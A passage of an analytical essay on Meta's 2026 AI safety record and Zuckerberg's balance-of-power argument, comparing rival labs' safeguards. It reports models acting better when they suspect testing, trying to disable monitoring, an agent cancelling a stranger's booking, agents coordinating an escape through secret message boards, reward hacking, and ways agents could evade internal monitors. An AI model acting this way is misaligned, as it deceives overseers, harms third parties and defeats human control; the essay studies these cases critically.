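Apollo also found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. The model's reasoning often identified a scenario as an "alignment test", sometimes mentioned Apollo by name, and stated that it should behave well because it was probably being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could not tell how much of the model's good behaviour came from real alignment and how much from awareness of the test.

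Meta then had another AI model search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. In the company's own alignment tests, Muse Spark suspected this in 10.9% of runs. The rate averaged 17.6% on public benchmarks but 1.0% on tests Meta had kept private. The model may have read about the public tests during training, or the private ones may have looked more realistic. Either explanation is a problem for outside reviewers, who mostly have to use public tests.

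The company then compared runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not. It reported a significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations. The total is unclear, because the detailed analysis refers to ten evaluations and its table lists nine. If ten is correct, the share affected is 30%, not 15%.

In all three, the model did better when it was suspicious. On questions that didn't give enough information to answer, it correctly declined 82% of the time when suspicious and 57% otherwise. When researchers asked about a chart they had not supplied, it invented an answer in 14% of suspicious runs and 32% of the others. It was also slightly better at deciding which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

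A rough calculation shows why Meta thought the effect on its overall results was small:

Inflation of the score = share of suspicious runs × (score when suspicious − score otherwise)

On the questions without enough information, the model was suspicious in 8.5% of runs, so awareness would have raised its average by about 0.085 × 25 = 2 points. If it had been suspicious in 60% of runs, the same 25-point difference would have added 15 points. A finding of little inflation in Meta's tests therefore does not show that inflation is small in tests where the model is suspicious much more often, as it was in Apollo's.

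The calculation also assumes that suspicion caused the difference and that the model always writes down its suspicions. Meta acknowledged that both assumptions may be false. Meta's table of effects omits MASK and Agentic Misalignment, the two tests for which the framework sets limits on a model's tendencies.

### Why Meta released it anyway

Meta based its decision mainly on the tests of dangerous abilities, in which Muse Spark seldom showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. In the chemistry and biology tests, its output mentioned that it might be under evaluation in at most 2.1% of runs, and its scores were about what Meta expected from a model of its general ability. A model that was withholding knowledge should have scored lower. Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural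 tests cannot rule this out.

The company also argued that Muse Spark lacked the skills to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and that people would use it in a chat assistant with limited tools. These are reasonable grounds for releasing that model in that product. They weaken each time the company improves the model or gives it more freedom to act, and Meta did both within a few months.

### The break-in during a test

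In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, Weiss reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026). According to Reuters, Meta promoted it as its most capable model for practical coding and for work as an agent.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's system during a cybersecurity test by Irregular, an independent firm that Meta uses for such work. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's service.

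Meta did not name the model in the statement. Reuters reported that The Information, citing unnamed sources, had identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the company's internal environment. The affected company remained unidentified. Meta said it was investigating.

The model may have broken in simply because it was following orders against the wrong target. To judge whether it was also misaligned, outsiders would need to know what limits its instructions set, whether it saw signs that the target was real, and whether it carried on after seeing them. They would also need to know who noticed the intrusion and how long that took, because control depends on people being able to stop the model.

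In April Meta had rated the cyber risk of the original Muse Spark as moderate or lower. On its first try, the model solved 65.4% of the challenges in a standard hacking benchmark, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of ten more complex attack scenarios. The break-in shows that a model can do real damage to a company while remaining well below the level Meta's framework treats as high risk. It does not prove the April rating wrong, even if the press reports named the right model, because Muse Spark 1.1 was a later version and the rating concerned attacks that cause mass casualties or huge financial losses.

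In the framework, Meta commits to updating a model's safety report promptly after a "major incident". An update would be especially useful here because the break-in concerned containment, which Meta had left among its emerging risks.

### Outside scrutiny by invitation

The break-in happened while a firm working for Meta was testing Muse Spark 1.1, even though the model's weights were private. Keeping them private did leave Meta better able to respond, since it could change or withdraw the model for all its users.

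Anyone can ask Meta AI questions, but outsiders can study Muse Spark in the ways that researchers studied Llama 3.3 only if Meta admits them. Meta has faced this problem itself as an outsider to other companies. It wrote in its safety report that it could not compare Muse Spark's evaluation awareness with that of competitors' models because it had no access to those models' full reasoning.

Invited scrutiny can still be valuable. Apollo found something unflattering, and Meta published it and investigated further. The closed model also came with far more evidence about loss of control than the 2025 framework would have required for an open one. But Meta chose the testers and decided how to present their findings. It gave no figures for how often Muse Spark tried to disable monitoring or copy itself, and nobody could repeat those experiments without Meta's permission.

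Zuckerberg had recommended wide scrutiny in 2024, but Meta now relied on a small number of testers, working under its own arrangements, to examine its most capable model. One of those testers had made the configuration error that let a model onto the internet. Careful testing of a closed model may well catch more than casual inspection of an open one, but that is an argument for the approach of the rivals Zuckerberg had criticised.

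## Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument and the return to open weights, August to December 2026

On 10 August 2026, five days after Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's system, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay on superintelligence. On the same day, Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of a much larger one.

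In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had applied the balance-of-power idea to criminals, arguing that institutions with more computing power would hold them in check. In the essay for Meta, he extended it to nearly every worry about AI, including unemployment, government surveillance and loss of control. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks other people discuss.

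### The argument of the essay

Zuckerberg's case for how people would keep control of superintelligence has four steps:

1. People want different and often conflicting things, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. It would have to put some people's values ahead of others'.
2. If many people and businesses each have a superintelligent agent that serves their own goals, the agents will compete and keep one another in check, as people and companies do in a market economy.
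3. People won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it acts against their interests. If billions of people use such agents, the agents must be aligned with their users.
4. Distributing superintelligence widely therefore produces both aligned agents and the balance of power that keeps people safe. The most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

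Zuckerberg illustrates mutual checks with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, their agents would find and repair the weaknesses first.

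Zuckerberg gives alignment a smaller role in this argument than most researchers do. He calls the hope of aligning a single benevolent superintelligence "fundamentally flawed". In his account, alignment makes agents trustworthy enough for people to adopt, and competition among the agents then provides the safety. The role he gives scrutiny has also changed since 2024, when he expected outside developers and researchers to study published models. He repeats that argument in the essay for computer security, but for loss of control he relies on scrutiny by the agents' billions of users.

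### Alignment to the individual

People disagree about values, and an AI that made decisions for everyone would have to favour some values over others. But so would any other way of organising the world, including one run by competing agents, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *AI #181*. Control is also a separate problem from disagreement about values, because an agent that ignores a command to stop, as Summer Yue's did while clearing her inbox, fails its owner whatever the owner's values are.

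Zuckerberg's example of the wrong kind of alignment is a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school, on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. He wants agents to share the goals of the person using them, within "important legal and safety boundaries". He doesn't specify the boundaries, although they determine what an agent does when its owner wants to hurt somebody. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, asked in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) what would happen if people valued bullying, harassment or misinformation. If Meta sets the boundaries for billions of agents, it will make some of the central decisions about values that Zuckerberg says no company should make.

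A small incident from the summer shows how hard it is to define alignment to one person. A man in Australia asked his agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve places weeks earlier than allowed. When he asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it found that it could cancel other people's reservations, and it cancelled the one in first place. He then asked it to undo this, but it could not.

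Andrew Curran, who publicised the story, argued that the agent was aligned with its user. If so, an agent can be fully aligned in Zuckerberg's sense and still harm a stranger. Mowshowitz disagreed, because the man obviously had not wanted his request carried out that way. On his view, the agent misjudged its user while doing the kind of errand people adopt agents for.

An agent belonging to the customer who lost the place might have noticed and objected, as Zuckerberg would expect, but it might also have cancelled somebody else's booking. The gym, which owns the system, could stop both agents by requiring all agents to get authorisation for cancellations.

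### Whether agents would check one another

Likewise, in the lawyer example, two equally good lawyers make a trial fairer because there is already a judge, a body of law and a way to enforce the verdict. Companies also compete under laws against fraud and theft. Zuckerberg would keep such institutions, but he has to show that the people running them could still enforce decisions on agents far more capable than themselves.

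Equal abilities also give less protection when attacking is much easier than defending. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton objected that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compared superintelligence to the dragons in a television series. There was a brutal peace while one family controlled them and a ruinous civil war when two sides had them.

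To address biological weapons, Zuckerberg proposes controlling the physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments, and he says he would change strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major disaster. But doing so took more expertise than it might with a superintelligent assistant. Waiting for harmful examples before changing strategy is reasonable if the first ones are small.

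Agents might also cooperate against people instead of keeping one another in check. Mowshowitz quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who asked why a balance of power would help if superintelligences "swarm together contrary to human preferences". Shavit thought this was already happening at several laboratories.

The clearest case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards and used them to coordinate their escape from the test environment. OpenAI found and deleted the boards, but the agents recreated them. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI had trained its models for months while they coordinated this way.

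These agents helped one another instead of keeping one another in check. But they all belonged to one company, while Zuckerberg's agents would serve owners with competing interests, so the break-in is weak evidence about how his would treat one another. It is more relevant to agents built on the same model. If billions of people used Meta's agent, the copies would share their training and probably many flaws, even though their owners had different goals. Having several leading laboratories whose models have different values would reduce this problem, and Zuckerberg says it would make the balance stronger.

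He drew a different lesson from the break-in, noting that Hugging Face had used openly available models to patch its vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz replied that it had needed them only because it refused on principle to join OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for trusted partners. Either way, open models helped a defender make repairs during a real attack, which is a more modest benefit than agents restraining one another beforehand.

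Competition between agents can also leave everyone worse off, even if every agent is perfectly loyal to its owner. Suppose ten people share a computer, and an extra hour on it is worth 3 points to whoever uses it but causes delays that take half a point from each of the ten. An agent that acts only for its owner will take the hour, for a net gain of 2.5 points. If all ten agents do this, each owner gains 3 points and loses 5. A single agent working for the whole group would not take the extra hours.

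The single agent does better here only because it serves the whole group, whereas Zuckerberg fears a superintelligence that serves its owner or itself. The ten people could also keep their separate agents and agree on a limit for each. But because they would have to agree, the example counts against his expectation that competing interests will naturally lead to good outcomes.

Rivals have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent, for instance, would each check the other's figures. But neither would have much reason to report a danger to a third person, and Zuckerberg does not propose giving any agent that duty.

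Mowshowitz's main objection applies even if the agents are aligned and nobody misuses them. If everyone has an equally capable agent, people who keep making their own decisions will lose to people who let their agents decide. For example, two shopkeepers might use agents to set prices, with one approving every change and the other letting the agent adjust prices each minute. The first will lose customers until she stops checking too. Competition would then push people to give up the control that Zuckerberg wants it to protect.

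A shopkeeper who hands routine decisions to an AI agent has not yet lost control, because she can still switch it off. But switching it off disrupts her business more as more of the business depends on it. Zuckerberg expects agents to work around the clock on people's health, careers and finances, and he does not discuss how owners would keep the practical ability to stop them.

### What adoption by billions would prove

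Zuckerberg reasons that people will adopt personal agents only if the agents are aligned with them, so once billions of people have adopted agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This follows if the premise is true, but people often use products that serve them imperfectly. Mowshowitz mentions that people kept using two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, despite obvious misalignment, because the models performed well.

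Billions of people used Facebook while it selected posts to maximise clicks, a criterion Meta later abandoned. Their use showed that they found the service worth having, but not that the software was designed to serve their goals. Austin raised a similar concern, that advertisers might pay to have Zuckerberg's promised free agents steer people towards their products. A user may never find out that a different recommendation would have been better.

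Ordinary use usually reveals frequent faults. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that an agent has a flaw that appears in one task out of 1,000. If 10,000 tasks pass without a problem, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 0.0005%, because it would almost certainly have appeared. Now suppose they also think there is a 10% chance that the agent would resist its owner, but only if it could permanently avoid being shut down. An agent with this flaw would also complete the 10,000 tasks without a problem, since none of them gave it the opportunity. The engineers should still put the chance of this flaw at about 10%, and a billion more ordinary tasks would hardly change that.

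Users can also scrutinise only what they see. Zuckerberg promises a private mode, similar to WhatsApp's encryption, in which even Meta cannot see a person's information. This would protect people from Meta and from governments, and many would not trust a personal agent without it. But it would also make it harder to notice patterns across many users' experiences. In its April 2026 framework, Meta counted automated monitoring of models in use among the main safeguards against loss of control. Such a monitor would have to run inside the private mode and report little or nothing to the company.

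Some researchers have become more optimistic about alignment for other reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, lead author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. But the article holds that some of the biggest problems are still far from solved. If the optimists are right, Zuckerberg's agents may be aligned, but researchers would need evidence from experiments as well as sales to know.

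### A hundredfold gain in efficiency

In the essay, the largest threat to a balance of power comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human direction. Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving system might in theory get "100x or more" intelligence out of the same electricity, and that one running on a fraction of the world's computing power could then outweigh everyone else combined.

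Effective compute means the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently a system uses it. If the self-improving system has a fraction f of the world's compute and uses it g times as efficiently as everyone else, its share of effective compute is

Share = g × f / (g × f + 1 − f)

A developer with 5% of the compute and a hundredfold efficiency gain that no one else has would hold 5 / (5 + 0.95), or about 84%, of the total effective compute. That share would be smaller if others had the improvement too.

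| Situation | Self-improving systems | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No gain in efficiency | 5% | 95% |
| One system with a private hundredfold gain | 84% | 16% |
| Two such systems, each with 5% of the compute | 46% each | 8% |
| Everyone has the gain | 5% | 95% |

Under this formula, a system that alone gets a hundred times as much from each chip needs just under 1% of the world's compute to match everyone else combined. Effective compute is only a rough measure of power, since a system would still need access to money, laboratories or machines to do much in the world. But Zuckerberg's 2024 reassurance that chips and energy limit how fast AI can improve is now less convincing, because a hundredfold gain per chip gets around much of that limit.

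Zuckerberg offers two answers. One is that several laboratories might reach recursive self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems could check each other. In the table, two such systems balance each other, but people and their ordinary agents are left with 8%. He writes that this would work if some or all of the systems were benevolent, but that it isn't clear there is any way to expect that.

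The laboratories would also have to reach self-improvement at nearly the same time. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg argues that competitors copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If a two-month lead is that valuable, a laboratory that reached self-improvement two months early might not face an equal rival.

His other answer is that people must direct the "significant majority" of intelligence towards their own goals. Meta and other companies committed to this would build so much compute that they could keep up in self-improvement using only a small part of it. This can work if they quickly pass the gains on to people's agents. Suppose these companies own half the world's compute, use 5% of the world total for self-improvement and 45% for people's agents, and apply the hundredfold gain to both. The self-improving systems would then have about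 10% of effective compute and people's agents about 89%.

If the gain stayed with the self-improving systems, however, they would again have 84%, even though people directed 95% of the hardware. To prevent this, somebody would have to make sure that the systems disclosed what they discovered. Zuckerberg states that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals, which he considers acceptable as long as the balance of power favours people. But a system with its own goals might have a reason to keep an improvement to itself, which would change the balance.

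The definition is also questionable, because a company could direct an AI to improve a particular model for a purpose people had chosen. Competition between personal agents does not resolve the alignment question of whether the system would adopt that purpose.

Zuckerberg's last precaution is for laboratories to watch the systems' objectives carefully and "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour. Meta had already seen signs of this in Muse Spark, which sometimes tried to disable monitoring in artificial tests and often recognised that it was being tested. Coordination would probably mean slowing down, but Zuckerberg warns elsewhere in the essay that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign competitors race ahead. He accepts that more time may be worthwhile when the American lead is longer. Mowshowitz doubted that Meta was keeping pace with its rivals, or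 that doing so would leave people in control.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI safety, asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Chan and Ortutay report that he called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Newton writes that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, had signed a statement asking the American government to develop a framework that would allow governments to slow AI development.

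A pause would address the race more directly than building more computing capacity, but some authority would have to enforce it, and Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power applies to that authority too. He reasonably argues that a government or company with sole access to superintelligence could be dangerous even if the machine obeyed perfectly. Newton agreed that such concentration would be terrifying, but criticised Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who has power instead of whether anyone can control the systems.

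### Access to an agent and control over it

Some of the essay's critics support open models. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important. He thought people would need shared access to it to protect voting systems and other infrastructure from AI hackers. But he said only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it designed, even fully open ones. He wanted as much competition as possible and support for open-source AI from outside large companies.

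Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, also shared the essay's goal. According to an AI-assisted round-up by Shimabukuro (2026), he objected that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. Two people whose agents run on Meta's computers may be equally matched when they negotiate, but neither can stop Meta from changing their agents.

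Meta's ability to change everyone's agent is an advantage in dealing with loss of control. If a fault appeared, the company could withdraw or repair every copy at once, as OpenAI did when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. But a mistake by Meta, or an intruder in its systems, could also affect every agent at once. Open weights give people independence from the company but remove its ability to withdraw or repair every copy. Zuckerberg uses "distribution" for both free access to a service and the release of weights, although they lead to different balances of power.

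### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta's releases after the essay included both kinds of distribution. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, also called parameters, and can run on a home computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta designed it for agents that work continuously on a person's own machine, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard permissive licence much less restrictive than Llama's. Someone who runs Glimmer at home can keep using it even if Meta disapproves or goes out of business.

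The larger release came two months later, on 15 October, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg had described Muse Spark 1.2 in August as the company's latest foundation model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the open model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and recommends it for programming and long tasks as an agent. The model can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had said that one reason for holding back some of the largest models was that they were impractical to run.

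The licence is less generous than Glimmer's. Many developers can use the model for free under what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the release as a partial reversal, and the licence supports that description.

Meta acknowledged that open weights raise additional concerns and gave the model extra safety training to address them. But on the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for further fine-tuning, and researchers had already shown that fine-tuning can remove most safeguards from open models. The extra safety training therefore mainly protects people who use the model without fine-tuning its safeguards away.

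Meta also evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the rules it now uses to decide on releases, and announced that the model had met the required thresholds. The important test for an open model is how dangerous it becomes after someone deliberately removes its safeguards. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss, but Meta had left it out when assessing the original, closed Muse Spark. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it reported "strong safeguards" but did not mention testing the model after malicious fine-tuning.

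Meta referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". It is unclear whether the company had published that report by early December. Whether the report comes before or after release matters more for open weights than for a closed service. If outside experts found a serious mistake in the evaluation of a closed model, Meta could restrict the model the same day, but people who had already downloaded Muse Spark Open could only be warned.

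The added danger from the release was probably limited, because people could already download stronger models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, welcomed Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but ranked it behind the best Chinese ones. He estimated that the gap between the two countries' best open models had shrunk by roughly half that week, thanks to Meta and another American company, Reflection. Users also now have more suppliers to choose from, which partly meets Lane's and Zuckerberg's wish for more competition.

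Mowshowitz had interpreted Meta's August plans less favourably, largely as an admission that its models were not among the very best. By that account, Meta publishes weights when doing so gives away little. The later releases fit this explanation fairly well.

### Muse Wonder and the model Meta kept closed

Meta had already released a newer model by the time it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark 1.3 came out at the start of September, and Meta would not say whether it would open that model's weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Shortly before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta also launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it intends to keep proprietary. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model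 Muse Spark Open*.

This is consistent with Zuckerberg's promise to release "some" open models. It also differs from the danger he described, of laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves, because a company can give the public access to a model without publishing it. But it puts Meta in the position he had warned about with other companies, in which the public depends on an institution that has better AI than anyone can run independently. He had called even a two-month lead incredibly valuable, and more than two months passed between his August promise and the release of the Muse Spark 1.2 weights.

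Security could be a good reason for the delay and for keeping Muse Wonder closed. If so, Zuckerberg accepts that for the most capable models, the risks of open release can outweigh the benefits of scrutiny and independence. His balance-of-power argument then has to depend on access to Meta's service, competition between laboratories, and open models that are somewhat weaker than the best.

### The board's power over releases

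Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He announced that Meta's independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. In the April framework, Meta had left such decisions to two senior staff members, so the board adds oversight above the people building the models. Zuckerberg encouraged other laboratories to adopt similar structures and suggested an industry-wide version.

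How much this restrains him depends on the directors. Meta is, in his words, a "founder-controlled company", so the board oversees a chief executive who has great influence over its membership. Directors would also need expert advice independent of Meta's staff to challenge technical judgments, such as whether a model was underperforming in its tests. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it reported that the model had met its thresholds but did not say whether the board had reviewed the decision.

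Zuckerberg also proposed that laboratories give the American government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help it secure critical systems. He wanted to let the government prepare without delaying releases. Mowshowitz called the proposal a very good idea for a different reason, which was that officials could test the models early and shut down development if necessary. He thought a few weeks would be far too short to secure the country's most important systems.

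Early access would at least let outsiders see a model before the public does. The board's new power, as Zuckerberg describes it, begins with a model's release. But the Hugging Face attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing internally, and a self-improving system of the kind he describes could gain its advantage inside a laboratory before anyone asked the board to approve a release.

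## How Meta's remedies differ from those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio, but Zuckerberg and LeCun did not. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction or how to prevent it, so signing it did not mean the three companies agreed on a remedy.

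By 2026 the division was no longer simply between Meta and the other companies. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the statement asking the American government to help build ways of slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Less than two weeks later, Zuckerberg warned in his essay against delaying American models by even a month.

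### How serious the leaders think the danger is

In 2015, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of ...", according to Platformer, though he has since written more about its benefits. An April 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers on the safety of general AI treated misalignment as one of the main ways such systems could cause severe harm. Zuckerberg also says he is concerned about controlling superintelligence, but he worries more about who owns it.

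Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is the fullest statement from a rival. He places himself between two views. The first, which resembles LeCun's, is that companies will train models to obey, and that a model, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has nowhere to get the impulse to turn on its owner. Amodei answers that companies have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in models they trained to follow instructions. The second view is that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. He considers this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof, and points out that models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text rather than a single goal.

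Like LeCun, Amodei denies that intelligence must bring a drive for power. But LeCun expects engineers to write a machine's motives, whereas Amodei thinks training can produce motives that nobody chose. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it was a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem with an instruction that few engineers would have thought of in advance. They told Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them find faults in the environments.

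Some safety advocates thought Amodei was too mild. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that the label "autonomy risks" played down the danger and that Amodei's essay considered only modest gains in ability. Amodei's position had hardened by September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up.

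### What they expect to keep models under control

Amodei wants four kinds of defence. Anthropic hopes to give Claude a stable character by training it on a "constitution", a long document that explains the values it should hold. Its researchers also study the model's internal workings, which Amodei compares to opening a working watch to see whether a part is about to fail. The company monitors its models in use and publishes the problems it finds. He also wants legislation, because one company's precautions do not protect people from a careless competitor.

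LeCun rejected training a character into the weights when he called for control "by design, not by fine-tuning". Anthropic also has some safeguards outside the model. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists isolated test environments and classifiers that block some actions by agents working inside the company. These safeguards are more like the safety filters that researchers tested on world models than like LeCun's guardrails.

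Amodei concedes that testing before release is weak evidence. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model internally so that it no longer believed it was being evaluated, it behaved worse. This required access to the model's weights. Outsiders can run similar experiments on an open model, so Anthropic's research supports part of Zuckerberg's case.

Amodei had answered the balance-of-power argument seven months before Zuckerberg's essay. He wrote that people differ enormously, but AI companies use similar training methods, and many systems may derive from a few base models. A method that fails for one could therefore fail for the others. If five agents each have a 10% chance of a flaw that makes them resist control, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all five have one is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the flaw comes from a training method they all share, the chance is 10%. Amodei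 added that even a few misaligned systems could do great damage with technologies that favour the attacker.

OpenAI combines several imperfect safeguards and releases models in stages to learn from how people use them. Zuckerberg similarly argues that wide use exposes faults, but OpenAI can withdraw a closed model. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper proposed training models to be trustworthy, but also monitoring them and limiting their access in case this failed, as a company might with an employee it did not fully trust. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all hope that AI will help with alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found training methods that improved results on tests of ten kinds of failure.

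### Whose values a model follows

Zuckerberg accuses most laboratories of using alignment to enforce "a centralized set of values", whereas Meta's agents would share their users' goals within legal and safety boundaries. Meta's rivals also let users direct their models, but have published more about the limits. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user. In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google aims to help users as much as possible without causing real-world harm or offence.

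Anthropic goes furthest in giving a model values of its own, but in its constitution it asks Claude to put human oversight of AI ahead of its other values for now. Claude may refuse an order it finds wrong, but it should not use lies or sabotage to stop people from correcting it. This requirement is narrower than the submission LeCun listed among his guardrails, and it partly avoids the conflict between obedience and empathy.

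The order of priorities matters when instructions conflict. Suppose a user tells an agent to switch off the software that records its actions because it slows the work down. An agent that puts oversight first should refuse, while one that puts its user's goals first will comply unless the company has ruled this out. Zuckerberg does not say whether Meta would rule it out.

Amodei compares a large population of AI systems that simply follow instructions to "a country of mercenaries" that a terrorist or a dictator could employ. Zuckerberg's objection is also fair, because a company that gives a model firm values decides what millions of people can get help with. Anthropic still makes these choices, although it publishes them so that others can criticise them.

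### What would stop a release

Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. If the ability is "Critical", it also requires them during development. In August 2026, the company announced that a new model, Astra, might have reached the critical level in hacking. Platformer reported that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, promised better-isolated test environments, and began introducing monitoring for all its agents. Platformer described this as the first time an AI company had publicly limited its own use of a model.

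The threshold concerned hacking, but the restrictions also help against loss of control, because an agent can do damage before it is released, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The halt was temporary. Altman wrote at the time that the company needed a little longer to release Astra safely, and by October members of the public were using GPT-6 Astra.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses loss of control more directly. It covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, and sets warning levels for reasoning that could help a model do so. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company reviews the argument that its safeguards are adequate. It extended this review to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Meta's 2026 framework also covers monitoring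 and AI that speeds up AI research.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It now publishes regular risk assessments. It has still held models back, and it gave Mythos to selected organisations first because of the model's hacking skills. All four companies currently interpret their own rules. Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

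### METR's two reviews of October 2026

Companies that keep their models closed can still give outside reviewers access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published two reviews in October 2026 that show how much such reviewers can learn and how much that depends on the access they get.

A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they could read the company's code, internal documents and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They tried to estimate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and to find out whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring.

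METR and Redwood Research found several ways an agent could in principle have avoided OpenAI's internal monitoring. This does not show that any agent did so, but it makes a clean monitoring record less reassuring. OpenAI was also not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI received a 61-page report and later told METR that it had fixed every weakness affecting its safeguards in production. METR had not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The exercise examined the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so the reviewers could not establish how well the expanded version worked.

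The second review concerned Anthropic's August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic based this rating on a chain of claims, including that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

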